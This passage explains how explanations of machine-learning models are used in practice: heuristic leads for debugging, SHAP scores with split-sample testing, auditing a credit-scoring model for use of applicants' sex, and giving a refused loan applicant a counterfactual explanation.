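A heuristic's list of leads is good enough for a developer to start debugging a model, even without a guarantee. But if none of the leads turns out to be real, the developer can't conclude that the model is sound, because the heuristic may have missed the fault.

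A scientist can also use SHAP scores to decide which markers to test. With 2,000 patients, for example, the scientist could choose promising markers using 1,000 and test them on the other 1,000. The test loses some power because it uses only half the patients, but it remains valid however the scientist chose the markers from the first half.

If changing only an applicant's recorded sex changes the score by more than the minimum effect, the model uses sex, and the auditor doesn't need a p-value to show it. To clear the model, the auditor has to test enough varied applicants to have a good chance of detecting such a change, and consider proxies such as postcode separately. If a fairness measure shows that the model is unfair, Bordt and colleagues suggest using explanations to investigate why.

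Customers usually have no access to the model and no training in statistics. Bordt and colleagues think most explanation methods are mainly useful to experts, but that people can understand counterfactuals without specialist knowledge. The refused applicant scored 30, and the bank accepts scores of up to 25. Reducing debt payments from 50% to 40% of income would lower the score to exactly 25, which the bank can confirm by running the model once. The bank can then tell the applicant, "If your debt payments were 40% of your income and nothing else had changed, we would have approved this loan." This statement applies only to this applicant and this version of the model, so the bank should also say how long it will honour it.
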